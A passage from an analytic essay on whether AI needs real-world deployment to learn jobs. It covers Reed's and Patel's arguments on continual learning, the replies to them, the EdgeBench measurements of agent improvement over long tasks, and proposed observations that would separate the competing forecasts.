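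Reed's last and more fundamental objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that what people want shows up only in what they choose, so the information doesn't exist until they choose. Even a perfect simulator couldn't contain customers' reactions to a product that nobody has offered them. For example, Reed doubts that a future Claude could design a better drone for Ukraine without advice from the front line or the chance to watch its first prototypes crash.

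This is a good argument about pricing, negotiation and new products, but it is much weaker for payroll, where the rules and the employee's contract mostly determine the right answer. Even in a market, a person can be skilled before having the latest information. An experienced product manager who joins a new company doesn't know its customers, but she knows how to run a trial and read the results. An AI could learn those methods in advance and collect the information as it works. Reed's premise shows that an AI needs contact with the market to do such work well, but not that it needs years of deployment before it can start.

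### What happens when copies pool what they learn?

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that people are useful mainly because they improve at a job as they do it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) He compares how today's models use written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a page of instructions. No student will play well on the first try, however good the instructions become.

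If models could learn on the job as people do, developers could combine what all the copies had learned, giving a single model experience of nearly every job at once, which no person could get. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and says it could happen without any further advance in algorithms. Like Reed, he thinks AI has to be deployed in the economy to improve, but he expects it to improve much faster once continual learning works.

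In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. That December, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, with partial versions arriving much sooner.

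Patel also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He suggested that ability might follow a power law in the number of copies. In the loop model with *b* = 0.1, for example, going from a thousand copies to a million would halve the error rate if each copy supplied the same number of records. For this reason, and because competitors had always caught up before, he didn't expect the first company with continual learning to gain a lead that others couldn't close.

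By August 2026 Patel put more weight on the advantage of being ahead. His *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* says that a company with the best model will attract more difficult work, learn from it and extend its lead. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it. Under continual learning, that delay would have meant losing four months of lessons from customers. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to businesses that allow training, or to keep their best models from those that refuse. He says combining many customers' separately trained versions into one model may be harder than updating each version, though he thinks developers will eventually manage it.

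Zvi Mowshowitz collects several replies to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The replies variously dispute his dates, his account of how models learn, and how much continual learning matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50 per cent chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expects AI to speed up algorithmic research so much that advances that seem to belong in 2032 will arrive much earlier. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. But Kokotajlo's view requires only that those researchers run and interpret experiments well enough to find the method, even if they can't learn as children do.

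Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes Patel's claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He thinks people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also expects that AI, by using far more data and computing power, will automate AI research before it can learn as well as the best human learners.

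Greenblatt adds a calculation that supports Patel's expectation of sudden change. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that developers will soon use 10^27 in a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. If AI learned as much as a person does from the same amount of computing, developers would already have enough computing to make it vastly superhuman. But if efficient learning needs much more computing per example, pooling experience could raise ability more slowly than Patel suggests.

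Mowshowitz thinks Patel underrates what people can do without continual learning, such as giving a model a large set of examples, searchable notes and specialised tools. He would bet on earlier dates than Patel's. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that notes and longer sessions can replace changes to a model's parameters for most practical purposes. The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues gives this view limited support. Written rules helped an agent when it repeated a task, but lessons from one task barely helped with another.

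Researchers have been working on continual learning for decades. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when training on new ones changes its parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said a much-discussed new method from Google probably just made the model forget a little less. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as something that had yet to work.

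### How fast do agents learn from an environment?

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, measured how much agents improve during a single long task. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each takes human experts 57 hours on average. The researchers ran each of five models on every task three times, for 12 hours each time. Including some longer runs, they collected roughly 38,000 hours of work.

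An agent can test its work with its own tools and submit versions to a hidden judge, which returns a score or a list of problems. The researchers record the best score so far and average it across tasks. The average closely follows a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent working, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β controls how suddenly the score rises. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1 (invented values). Doubling the time from one hour to two then raises the score from 30 to 40, but doubling it from 12 hours to 24 raises the score only from 55.4 to 57.6.

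The fit is very close. Curves based on the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour results to within about one point. But only the average is this smooth, and single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of around 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Zhu and colleagues offer a theory in which solving one part of a task helps with solving others, but the close fit doesn't show that the theory is right.

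A best-so-far score can also rise by luck, since more attempts give more chances of a high score. To check this, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six separate runs. So the agent gained about 7 points from its earlier experience.

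Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where models made similarly poor first attempts, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The researchers estimate that the speed of improvement doubles roughly every three months. This trend is encouraging for Davidson's in-context route, but similar first scores don't prove that the models knew equally little. A newer model may have practised related tasks during training and need only a hint to use that knowledge.

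The results are less informative about jobs without a reliable judge. In a task that reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal, an agent submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Few managers would grade that many drafts of a report. Some of the professional tasks have feedback designed to resemble a client's review, and Opus 4.8 scored 47.0 on that group after 12 hours. But the designers had already decided what the client wanted, so the results don't test Reed's objection that developers often can't know what a client wants.

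The agents' parameters never changed either. Everything an agent learned stayed in its session and its files, and the test didn't measure whether that learning helped with a different task. In terms of Patel's argument, *EdgeBench* measures how much one agent improves during a long session, but not whether later agents start out any better.

### Operating a computer

Most office work happens on a screen, so agents that can operate ordinary software would be able to do tasks in many jobs. *EdgeBench*, however, excludes tasks whose main difficulty is seeing and operating a screen.

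Patel gave three reasons to expect slow progress here. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. There is no large collection of recorded computer use for pretraining. Even methods that look simple in hindsight took researchers a long time to get working. He was responding to Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken, who expected agents to handle tasks like a business's taxes by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz replies that taxes consist of many small steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a field, and that developers can train and check most of these separately.

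Checking steps separately, however, can overstate how well an agent does the whole job. Suppose a tax return has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. A test that gives partial credit would score the agent at 95 per cent. If errors are independent, a test that requires a perfect return would score it at about 36 per cent (0.95^20). Results from two computer-use benchmarks are comparable only if both use the same kind of scoring. For example, the low success rate on Browser Use's harder tasks counted only perfect results, so models may still have got most of each task right.

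Computer use is a useful test of the wider dispute because web text contains few records of it, but developers can copy much of the software. If agents that practise mainly on copies become reliable at unfamiliar office programs, Reed's premise about simulation will look much too strong for this kind of work. That result would not show whether the agents knew what to do with the programs, such as which expenses to question.

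### Which observations would separate the forecasts?

Despite their different conclusions, both sides expect superintelligence to be possible and think today's methods need too much data to learn most jobs quickly. They also expect real-world experiments to take time. Transformer's example is a drug to slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. Transformer describes the dispute as one about timing, with one side expecting the transformation of the world to begin within months of AI automating its own research, and the other expecting the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

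Their arguments lead to different predictions, though neither Reed nor Davidson sets them out this way:

| Situation | Expected on Reed's view | Expected on Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Developers try a learning method built on code and mathematics in an unfamiliar accounting job | It needs much more practice than a new employee | After enough research, it learns about as fast as a new employee |
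| Scores in simulated jobs rise sharply | Customers' results improve much less | Customers' results improve too, if developers checked for transfer |
| A developer has few customers in an occupation | Its AI stays weak at that work | A few months of recordings are enough to catch up |
| AI takes over AI research | Other skills improve at the pace of deployment | If an explosion follows, AI learns most work in competitive industries within about a year of it |

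Researchers could study the first two situations now. They could give a model and a group of new employees the same week of instruction in an accounting system that neither had seen, then compare their work. If the model did worse today, that wouldn't refute Davidson, since he expects the efficient learner to come later. But if the gap didn't narrow in repeated tests while models became much better at coding, his forecast would be harder to believe.

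*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests that separate the effect of better data from that of other sources of progress in AI software. If most progress came from data made by human experts, automated researchers would find it harder to sustain that progress alone. Davidson's case would be stronger if algorithms had become much more sample-efficient on unchanged data.

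Patel's view instead predicts that once models can learn on the job, a widely used model will improve at work its developer never specifically trained it for, and will improve faster than an equally good model with few users. If the benefit fades after the first thousand copies in each occupation, a smaller competitor could keep up. Reed suggests that AI companies may respond to the lack of data by taking over whole lines of business. That would suggest they value direct experience of the work, though they might do it simply because the businesses are profitable.

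Developers' secrecy about training data makes all of these observations harder to interpret. If a new model suddenly became good at insurance claims, Davidson could credit a better learning algorithm, Mechanize could credit a better environment, and Reed could suspect that the developer had obtained an insurer's records. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if the developer disclosed the data.
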